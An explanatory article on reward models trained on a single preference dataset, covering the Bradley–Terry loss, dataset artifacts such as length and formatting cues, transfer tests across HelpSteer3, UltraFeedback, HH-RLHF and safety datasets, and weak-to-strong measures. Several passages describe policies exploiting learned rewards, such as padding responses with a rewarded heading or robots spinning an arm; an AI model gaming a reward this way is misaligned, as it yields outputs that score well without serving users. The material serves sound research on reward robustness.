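# Reward models trained on a single preference dataset: source-specific artifacts, failure on other domains, and representation-level remedies

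## How a reward model is trained, and what changes between preference datasets

A reward model is a language model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI model preferred one to the other, so that it gives preferred responses higher scores. They then use the scores to select or improve the output of other AI systems. The pairs come from preference datasets, which differ in their prompts, response writers and annotators. A reward model trained on only one dataset can rank new pairs from that dataset well but rank pairs from another badly, partly because it has learned features specific to how the first dataset was made. Researchers have tried to fix this by constraining the model's internal representations and by changing the training data.

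In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it. Their argument rested on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They also acknowledged that machine learning systems perform poorly outside their training distribution.

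### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The reward model processes each response separately, together with the prompt. Its main part, the backbone, is a pretrained language model, which splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state. In an ordinary language model, a final output layer turns the last layer's hidden states into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a reward head in its place, usually a single linear map:

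$$r_\theta(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is normally the last layer's hidden state at the final token, $w$ and $b$ are the head's parameters, and $\theta$ is all the model's parameters. The head can therefore use only the information in $h(x,y)$ to tell a good response from a bad one.

The comparison between the two responses enters only through the loss. The Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

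$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training minimises the average loss over the dataset. If the chosen response gets a reward of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. Swapping the two rewards lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31. Equal rewards give a loss of 0.69.

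This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a reward of 1.5 has no fixed meaning across prompts. The loss also contains no information about why the annotator chose a response, so any feature that is more common in chosen than in rejected responses can help lower it.

Training normally updates the backbone as well as the head, either directly or through small added matrices. The same text then produces different hidden states than it did in the pretrained model, which is called representation drift.

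Some experiments on transfer between datasets use weak-to-strong training. A weaker reward model learns from a dataset's own preference labels (the gold labels) and then labels more pairs, and a stronger model trains on those new labels. Researchers use this setup to imitate a situation where people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. For example, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and an eight-billion-parameter one as the student.

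### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the language model's responses, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used their reward model in both ways in *UltraFeedback*.

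Both uses search for high scores, whether or not the responses deserve them. RLHF adds a further difficulty because the language model's responses move away from those in the preference pairs as it trains. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the effect by training a separate reward model on each half of their data. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and scored its responses with the second. The average scores from the two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. Both halves came from the same dataset, so this divergence arose without any change of annotators or prompts.

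A reward model may misjudge a response from a kind of writer absent from its training data. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance, while the other was fluent and detailed but wrong about the number of electors. The models strongly favoured the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because Anthropic researchers had written that answer by hand, whereas the training data contained only machine-written responses.

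Reward models are also worse at selecting the best response when they are trained on a different dataset from the one they are tested on. Le and colleagues had reward models choose among four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. A model trained on UltraFeedback found the best response 53.6% of the time, while a model trained in the same way on HelpSteer3 found it 45.2% of the time.

### The datasets that recur

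The source is the dataset a reward model trains on, and a target is any different dataset it is tested or used on. Domain shift is any difference between the two in prompts, responses, response generators or labelling policy (the rules and habits annotators follow when choosing the preferred response). In-distribution accuracy is the share of held-out source pairs the model ranks correctly, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share for target pairs.

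Le and colleagues measured six widely used datasets, not including SHP, with the Llama 3 tokenizer. The table gives lengths as mean token counts, and its last column shows the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

| Dataset | Who or what supplied the labels | Prompt | Chosen response | Chosen is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Crowdworkers | 162 | 56 | 59% |
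| HelpSteer3 | Three to five human annotators per pair | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Crowdworkers | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans together with AI | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Not stated | 137 | 47 | 34% |
| SHP | Reddit voters | – | – | – |

Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless are the two parts of the HH-RLHF dataset. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to talk with Anthropic's language models and pick between two replies at each turn. In the Helpful part, the workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the Harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the reply labelled "chosen" in the dataset is the one they did not pick. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful"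 meant.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset, HelpSteer3 for short, for which they collected responses from 17 models and asked annotators to grade each comparison from "slightly better" to "much better". They kept the three grades that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those three diverged widely. Labelling policy can vary even within one dataset like this. One company, Scale AI, supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another, Translated, supplied those for multilingual prompts. Scale AI's annotators tended to give firm verdicts, while Translated's verdicts clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that either the companies trained their annotators differently or the multilingual prompts were easier.

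UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Cui and colleagues drew four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep writing style from correlating with quality, they included models of different sizes from the same family, so that responses in a similar style would vary in quality. But the pool also included GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues point to evidence that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it.

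For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) generated responses with Llama-family models and employed more than 28 annotators, who worked with an AI system. For part of the data, they collected two judgements on each pair, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

RAIL is harder to characterise. Le and colleagues say its labels are based on several responsible-AI criteria, and they cite *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025). *RAIL in the Wild* defines eight such criteria, including fairness, safety, privacy and transparency, and applies them to values that Claude expressed in real conversations, but it describes no preference pairs. Neither group states who or what decided which response in a pair was better, which is a reason to interpret results on RAIL cautiously.

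Unlike all of these, the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) contains responses written by people. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford (2023) took pairs of Reddit comments on the same post and inferred a preference when the later comment had the higher score. Earlier comments have more time to gain votes, so a later comment that overtakes an earlier one presumably did so on merit. However, voters could see the running score, and a high score attracts more votes. The dataset covers 18 Reddit forums, and its creators warn that a model trained on the cooking forum will do poorly on one about cars.

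### One rule, opposite results

A reward model that has learned only to score the longer response higher would rank 59% of pairs correctly on Anthropic Helpful but only 34% on RAIL, where guessing would get 50%. On the other part of Anthropic's data it would rank 43% correctly, even though Anthropic collected both parts with similar workers and models. The two parts differ in their prompts and in the question the workers answered. A brief refusal is often the better reply to a harmful request.

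Length is still a weak cue. Le and colleagues' larger Llama model, trained on gold labels, ranked about 73% of held-out Anthropic Helpful pairs correctly, which no rule based on length alone could achieve. These percentages show that a cue that improves accuracy on the source dataset can reduce it on a target dataset, and that in-distribution accuracy does not reveal the problem. They do not prove that length is irrelevant to quality, since a fuller answer to a practical question may be more useful.

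### Artifacts, differences in preference and label noise

A source-specific artifact is a feature that predicts the labels in one dataset because of how the dataset was built, not because people generally prefer it. Wang and colleagues describe an example in RewardBench, a popular test set for reward models. In its mathematics pairs, the chosen responses put the final answer in a typeset box, and the rejected responses put it after the heading "# Answer". A program that looked only for the box could rank these pairs correctly without checking any mathematics.

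A real difference in what annotators want can produce the same drop in accuracy on a new dataset. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. The annotators had applied different standards, and a response that fully answers a dangerous request can be both the most helpful and the most harmful. Removing an artifact would not resolve this conflict. Training on both kinds of data did help, and the models learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

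Label noise is mistakes and inconsistencies in the labels that follow no usable pattern. On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect different standards. But the largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which would be expected if training had averaged out some individual errors. Such noise limits the accuracy a model can reach, but does not by itself cause the model to learn a false rule.

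Labels that follow a dataset's own rule can be mistaken for noise. Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF marked the safer of two responses, so the chosen response can still be unsafe when both are. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that an AI filter judged 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe, and discusses this as label noise, but most of these labels may be correct by the dataset's rule. Some are wrong. In one pair about hiding a licence plate to steal petrol, the chosen response helps with the crime and the rejected one does not. Discarding every pair with an unsafe chosen response removes both correct and incorrect labels, and changes what the remaining labels mean. This matters more when developers pool sources, as in the training mixture of *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), where "chosen" covers crowdworkers' judgements, Reddit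 votes, safety comparisons and GPT-4's scores.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the chosen conversations in Anthropic Harmless. Only 11.8% contained the hoped-for refusal or explanation. In 43.7% the chosen response was harmful, and in 44.5% it was harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The crowdworkers chose reasonably, since nonsense is better than abuse, but nonsense won so often because the alternatives in this dataset were so bad. A reward model that learns to score failed responses highly will misjudge any target dataset in which the competing response is a competent answer.

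## Why training on one source teaches a reward model its artifacts

A reward model learns artifacts because doing so lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on the source. Neither perfect training nor more pairs of the same kind prevents this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the loss-minimising reward function from the way a dataset's chosen and rejected responses arise.

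### The reward that minimises the loss

Suppose that, for each prompt $x$, the chosen responses in a dataset are draws from one distribution, $p_+(y\mid x)$, and the rejected responses are independent draws from another, $p_-(y\mid x)$. The loss is then lowest when

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

plus any constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt.

To prove this, take two responses to one prompt, $a$ and $b$. In the dataset, $a$ is chosen and $b$ rejected with probability $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and the reverse happens with probability $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that $a$ is the chosen response. In the Bradley–Terry model these odds are $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$, and the two expressions match for every pair if $r$ is the log ratio above.

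The formula gives a response a high reward if it is more typical of the chosen group than of the rejected group, for whatever reason, and has no separate term for quality. Suppose a stock opening phrase occurs in 20% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones, and is independent of the responses' other features within each group. The ideal reward model scores a response with the phrase about 0.81 higher than the same response without it. The bonus is the same whether annotators liked the phrase or it was common in the output of a model that wrote better answers.

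In an extreme case, one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. The ratio $p_+/p_-$ then compares how likely each model was to write the text, so the ideal reward model detects authorship. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built data of this kind in *More is Less*, with chosen responses from GPT-4o and rejected responses from the smaller model they were training. A linear classifier separated the two groups with almost no overlap, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. When the smaller model wrote both responses and a reward model picked the better one, the groups overlapped more and the loss fell slowly. These experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO loss has the same Bradley–Terry form, so the same kinds of feature can lower it.

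Preference data can contain artifacts even when the same model writes both responses. *Icon$^{2}$* (2025) describes this risk in data where a model is instructed to be helpful when writing the chosen responses and unhelpful when writing the rejected ones. Even if the training data omits these instructions, they can leave superficial marks on the responses. Different sampling settings can also leave such marks.

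Independence between the chosen and rejected response is a strong assumption that fails, for example, when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues therefore proved a second result that holds for any preference dataset. For each pair of responses, the dataset's preference probability is how often one is chosen when the two appear together. The Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between these probabilities and the model's. Training thus fits the source's preferences as closely as a single score per response allows. Pairs that never occur in the source do not enter the average, so the model's rankings of them depend on how it generalises.

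### A worked example

A two-feature example shows how an artifact can do harm with or without lowering accuracy. In each pair of responses, exactly one has a core feature, such as a correct answer, and exactly one has an artifact, such as a particular heading. The response with the core feature is chosen 80% of the time in both the source and the target. The response with the artifact is chosen with probability $q$ in the source but 50% of the time in the target. The positions of the two features are independent given the label.

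The reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The weights that minimise the source loss are the log odds of each feature:

$$w_{\text{core}} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386, \qquad w_{\text{artifact}} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The artifact gets zero weight only if $q$ is 0.5. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature to the optimal model at two values of $q$.

| Model | Artifact weight | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Source loss | Target loss |
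|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Optimum at $q=0.75$ | 1.099 | 80% | 80% | 0.415 | 0.597 |
| Optimum at $q=0.85$ | 1.735 | 85% | 50% | 0.321 | 0.740 |

At $q=0.75$, the core feature has the larger weight and decides every pair, so the model ranks 80% of pairs correctly on both datasets. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't reveal that the model's predicted probabilities are wrong on the target. When both features favour the same response, the model gives that response a 0.923 probability of being preferred. When they conflict, it gives the response with the core feature a probability of 0.571. The correct probability on the target is 0.8 in both cases.

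A language model trained against this reward can still exploit the artifact by adding the heading to any response that lacks it, which raises the reward by 1.099 without improving the answer. The danger is greater for a feature that varies by degree, such as length. If each further unit adds the same amount to the reward, two units add 2.197, which is more than the core feature adds.

Once $q$ exceeds 0.8, the artifact outweighs the core feature and decides every pair. At $q=0.85$ this raises source accuracy by five points and reduces target accuracy to chance. The target loss of 0.740 is higher than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every response the same reward. A developer who chose between models by source accuracy would pick the one that performs at chance on the target.

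### Why more data from the same source does not help

In the example, more source pairs only bring the artifact's weight closer to $\ln(q/(1-q))$. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result for DPO with a reward that is linear in fixed features, in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They split the error on a target into a part that shrinks as the training set grows and a part that depends on the difference between the source and target datasets. More source pairs reduce only the first part.

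Their analysis also shows which statistics of the data give an artifact its weight. Let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be the differences between the chosen and rejected response in a core feature and an artifact. When the differences in reward are small, the artifact's weight at the optimum is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[d_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s] - \mathbb{E}[d_c d_s]\,\mathbb{E}[d_c]$$

The first term is nonzero if the artifact's frequency differs between chosen and rejected responses. The second is nonzero if the artifact is correlated with the core feature and the core feature's average also differs between the two groups. Moya and colleagues conclude that either a difference in the artifact's frequency or a correlation with the core feature generally gives the artifact some weight, unless the terms cancel.

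The artifact's weight cancels when the artifact adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides. Suppose the artifact accompanies the core feature in 90% of pairs, whatever the label. It then agrees with the label 74% of the time, but only because the core feature does, so its optimal weight is zero. If the model cannot detect the core feature, the artifact is its only evidence and gets a weight of 1.05. For example, a reward model that cannot check a mathematical proof is more likely to score how the proof looks.

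A reward model can also learn artifacts early in training. If all responses start with equal rewards, the first gradient step changes each feature's weight in proportion to that feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses. In the worked example with $q=0.75$, this step moves the artifact's weight five-sixths as far as the core feature's.

Moya and colleagues tested these predictions outside the linear case. They trained a small neural network on artificial data in which it could not observe the core and spurious features separately. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network's accuracy stayed near 25%, even as the training set grew. They then trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and similar details only correlated with the answer. Accuracy was 92.25%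 on data like the training set, 74.00% when they suppressed the correlation and 64.20% when they reversed it. Because they designed the irrelevant details to be predictive, these results demonstrate the mechanism but do not estimate the size of the problem in ordinary preference data.

### Margin and connectivity

A reward model can transfer poorly because it learned an artifact of its source or because the source has too few comparisons of the kind that matter on the target. Pukdee and colleagues analysed the second problem with two quantities.

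The margin is the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt:

$$\Delta_r(x;y,y') = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

If the true margin is large, the learned margin can be fairly inaccurate and still have the right sign, so the model ranks the pair correctly.

Connectivity describes how well the source pairs determine the rewards that matter on the target. Take any two reward functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could learn, from the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all such functions. Measure how much their margins differ on source pairs, and divide by how much they differ on target pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can approach:

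$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

A low value means that two reward functions can be almost the same on the source but differ greatly on the target, so the source labels give little basis for choosing between them. For a linear reward head on fixed hidden states, this happens when the source's paired responses hardly differ along some direction but the target's differ a lot. For instance, a source without code might provide little evidence of how much weight the head should give to working code.

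The accuracy bound combines the two quantities. Let $r^*$ be the reward function that the source labels follow and $\hat r$ the one the model learns. With high probability,

$$\text{accuracy}(\hat r) \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\cdot C}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\right]$$

Here $D$ is a constant, and $C$ increases with the flexibility of the set of reward functions and generally decreases with the size of the training set. In the theorem, each target pair consists of two independent responses, and the denominator of $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is half the one shown above. For any threshold $k$, the first term is the share of target pairs whose true margin is at least $k$, and the second is an upper bound on the share whose learned margin is off by at least $k$. If 90% of pairs have a true margin of at least $k$ and the second term is 0.1, the model ranks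 at least 80% of pairs correctly. Halving the connectivity doubles the second term and lowers this guarantee to 70%.

In simulations with 16 items and a known reward function, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they sampled the rejected responses. Sampling mostly very bad or mostly very good responses gave low connectivity and low accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Adjusting the sampling to raise connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

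In the bound, "accuracy" means agreement with $r^*$, the reward that the source labels follow, so if those labels favour an artifact, $r^*$ does too. Better coverage therefore does not correct a misleading label pattern. In the worked example at $q=0.85$, connectivity is 0.58, compared with 1 when source and target pairs have the same distribution, yet the model ranks target pairs no better than chance. The source pairs vary enough to determine both weights, but those weights are wrong for the target.

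### Four sources tested on one target

Pukdee and colleagues also compared four real preference datasets. They took hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned language model, and trained only a linear reward head on 10,000 pairs from each source. They tested every head on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which they relabelled with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives averages over five runs.

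| Source | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The heads trained on other sources scored 3.8 to 8.2 points lower than the one trained on UltraFeedback, far more than scores varied between runs. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the two lowest scores, from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, to a mismatch in subject, since both datasets contain many safety comparisons and UltraFeedback consists mostly of general requests. SHP scored higher than both despite having the smallest margins, and they attribute this to its high connectivity. People wrote SHP's responses, unlike UltraFeedback's, so similarity in the kind of writer cannot explain the result.

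This is limited support for the theory. With two explanatory quantities and only four datasets, many different rankings would have fitted. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly larger margins, but its accuracy is no higher. The margins in the table also come from the learned rewards, while the theorem concerns margins under the true reward.

By definition, connectivity is 1 when the source and target pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback scores only 0.0009 against its own test set, and SHP scores higher. The values are therefore at best useful for comparing sources within this experiment. A developer could not apply a fixed threshold to them to decide whether a reward model is safe to use elsewhere.

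Accuracy here means agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2, so a head could score lower for differing from that model even where people would prefer the head's choice. But relabelling applies the same standard to all four heads, including the UltraFeedback head, which was trained on GPT-4's labels.

Representation drift, which some researchers blame for poor transfer, cannot have caused any of the gap in this experiment, because Pukdee and colleagues kept the backbone frozen. The hidden states were identical for all four sources and did not change during training. The four heads differed only in how they weighted the same information, and a pretrained model's hidden states already contain plenty of information that a head can wrongly rely on. Drift may still cause further losses when developers train the whole model, but preventing it would not remove a gap like this one. The experiment also does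 not show how much of the gap comes from artifacts, since the sources differ in coverage and in what their annotators wanted.

### Earlier evidence from simulated robots

Before researchers studied transfer between language datasets, they had already seen reward models reach high accuracy while learning a badly wrong reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons between the movements of simulated robots. They generated the labels from a known true reward so they could check what the models had learned. For each of three tasks, they then trained one robot controller against a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons and another against the true reward.

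| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the worse controller higher, so the optimisation itself had worked. In the feeding task, most recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two are equal in front of the face, but behind the head the signed distance keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth. In the reaching task, successful movements happened to be slightly faster, and the robot learned to spin its arm.

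These failures resemble the worked example at $q=0.75$, where testing on data like the training data does not reveal the flaw but optimising against the reward model does. Here the robot's own training produced the unfamiliar cases, rather than a change of dataset. The reward models were small networks that took physical measurements as input, so the success rates do not carry over to language models.

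Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the problem worse. Removing irrelevant measurements from the reaching task improved the robot's performance greatly but test accuracy only slightly. Noise in the labels lowered the robot's performance while test accuracy stayed high, and one reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. When the reward model for the feeding task could not observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward model had put more weight on the measurements it still had, including joint angles unrelated to the true reward.

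## Measuring how well a reward model transfers to other datasets

A transfer test compares a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own source with its accuracy on pairs from other datasets. The results are easy to misread because some datasets are harder to rank than others. A drop from 91% on the model's own source to 70% elsewhere may be due almost entirely to harder pairs rather than poor transfer.

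### The procedure

1. Choose several preference datasets that concern the same broad quality, such as helpfulness.
2. Train one reward model on each dataset, starting from the same pretrained model.
3. Make every choice about training, such as its length or the strength of a regulariser, with validation pairs from the source alone.
4. Test every model on every dataset's test pairs.

Testing a reward model only on datasets that judge the same broad quality keeps open conflicts between standards out of the measurement. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness models, for example, did worse than chance on harmlessness, but that result is little evidence about artifacts because the two standards can conflict.

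The third step should not use target data. Picking the checkpoint with the best target accuracy fits the model to that target, so the accuracy no longer estimates performance on an unfamiliar dataset. The models trained on the target itself serve only as a reference for how hard its pairs are.

The number of test pairs limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the measured accuracy could be off by nearly three points either way. Retraining with new random seeds doesn't reduce this error, since every run uses the same test pairs.

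Le and colleagues applied the procedure to three helpfulness datasets (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They used the Llama teacher and student described earlier and a Qwen pair (Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B), and averaged the results over three seeds.

They dropped pairs with tied scores and divided each training set in half. They trained the teacher on gold labels for one half, used it to label the other half with probabilities, and trained the student on those probabilities. For comparison, they also trained the larger model directly on gold labels. They trained all models for three epochs (passes through the data) with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of the full backbone. The test sets range from 915 pairs for HelpSteer3 to 2,332 for Anthropic Helpful.

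### Accuracy with gold labels

The gold-label models show how well transfer works without the complication of a weak teacher. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B on the helpfulness datasets, with in-distribution results in bold:

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | **79.3%** | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | **72.6%** | 71.5% |
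| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | **77.3%** |

And on the harmlessness datasets:

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | **72.5%** | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | **89.3%** | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | **91.1%** |

The informative comparison is between models tested on the same pairs, which are in the same column. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 61.0%, while the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores 72.6%. The difference of 11.7 points is the transfer gap from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful.

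Comparing one reward model's accuracy across test sets mixes how well it transfers with how hard each test set is. The model trained on RAIL scores 91.1% on RAIL and 70.2% on Anthropic Harmless. The model trained on Anthropic Harmless reaches only 72.5% on that same test set, so the transfer gap is 2.3 points.

In the helpfulness table, every model trained on another dataset scores 3.8 to 11.7 points lower than the model trained on the target dataset. None of the three training datasets is clearly the best for transfer, since their average gaps on the other two lie between 7.7 and 8.7 points. The Qwen models follow the same pattern. For example, Qwen3-8B trained on HelpSteer3 scores 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 71.3% for the model trained on Anthropic Helpful.

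### When a model trained elsewhere does better

The order reverses on PKU-SafeRLHF. The RAIL model ranks 96.5% of the dataset's pairs correctly and the Anthropic Harmless model 92.6%, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself reaches only 89.3%. The corresponding Qwen models score 95.3%, 93.2% and 88.1%, so an unlucky training run probably isn't the cause. Even the one-billion-parameter Llama teacher, trained on 3,931 RAIL pairs, scores 93.6%.

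This is unexpected because, given what Pukdee and colleagues proved about the Bradley–Terry loss, a model trained on enough data should be hard to beat on new pairs from the same source.

Errors in the training labels are one possible explanation. Ji and colleagues found that any two of the groups they compared for PKU-SafeRLHF (GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality inspectors, project managers and researchers) agreed between 82% and 88% of the time. A large model could memorise some of the mistakes in three epochs. The results for students trained on weak labels fit this explanation. The Llama student outscored the gold-label model on PKU-SafeRLHF with all four methods that Le and colleagues tried, reaching 90.8% to 93.9%, perhaps because a teacher's probabilities smooth out individual errors.

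However, every model would have scored well below 96.5% on a test set with that many random errors, so label noise can explain the reversal only if the test pairs have fewer labeling errors than the training pairs.

The test pairs may also be easy for any model that can generally tell safe responses from unsafe ones. For each prompt, Ji and colleagues generated ten candidates for the second response and picked one of the three least similar to the first response, which makes clear contrasts more likely. Le and colleagues then removed ties. Easy pairs would explain why models trained on other datasets score so high, but not why training on PKU-SafeRLHF gives a worse result.

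Reward models trained on RAIL and Anthropic Harmless may instead learn a simple cue, such as a preference for refusals, that happens to match the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Length alone is far too weak a cue, since always choosing the shorter response would get at most 62% of these pairs right.

Le and colleagues did not test these explanations. A developer who finds such a reversal can examine the pairs on which the two models disagree. Of the 1,222 test pairs here, there must be at least 88 that the RAIL model ranks as labeled and the PKU-SafeRLHF model does not. If new annotators agree with the dataset's labels on those pairs, the PKU-SafeRLHF model has learned something wrong. If they disagree, the RAIL model's extra accuracy comes from a bias it shares with the test set.

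The reversal also means that the model trained on the target is a reference point, not an upper limit. A high score on PKU-SafeRLHF is weak evidence of a good safety model, because so many models get one. The Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF transfers badly, with gaps of 7.7 points on Anthropic Harmless and 9.9 on RAIL.

### Three measures for weak-to-strong training

Le and colleagues use three measures to assess whether a student that learns from a weak teacher's labels outperforms the teacher, and on which data. Let $A_w(S,E)$ be the accuracy of the teacher trained on source $S$ and tested on dataset $E$, and let $A_m(S,E)$ be the student's.

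Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain (WRG) is the student's advantage on the source:

$$\mathrm{WRG}(S) = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

Absolute OOD Gain (AOG) is its advantage on a target $T$, where OOD stands for out-of-distribution:

$$\mathrm{AOG}(S,T) = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

Net Transfer Score (NTS) subtracts a penalty from AOG if the student does worse than the teacher on the source:

$$\mathrm{NTS}(S,T) = \mathrm{AOG}(S,T) - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)$$

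Two ways of training Llama on HelpSteer3 show how the measures differ. In the Naive method, the student simply fits the teacher's probabilities. In SEAM, the pretrained strong model writes reasons for and against each response, based on stated principles, and the weak model uses them to choose the label. The accuracies are:

| Model trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
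|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.03% | 52.96% | 63.89% |
| Naive student | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
| SEAM student | 58.36% | 62.91% | 70.14% |
| Strong model, gold labels | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |

For the Naive student, WRG is 75.74 − 74.03 = 1.71. Its AOG is 54.42 − 52.96 = 1.46 on Anthropic Helpful and 68.69 − 63.89 = 4.80 on UltraFeedback. Because the student scores higher than its teacher on the source dataset, there is no penalty, and NTS equals AOG.

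For the SEAM student, WRG is 58.36 − 74.03 = −15.67. Its AOG is 9.95 on Anthropic Helpful and 6.25 on UltraFeedback, both higher than the Naive student's. Subtracting the penalty of 15.67 gives NTS values of −5.72 and −9.42.

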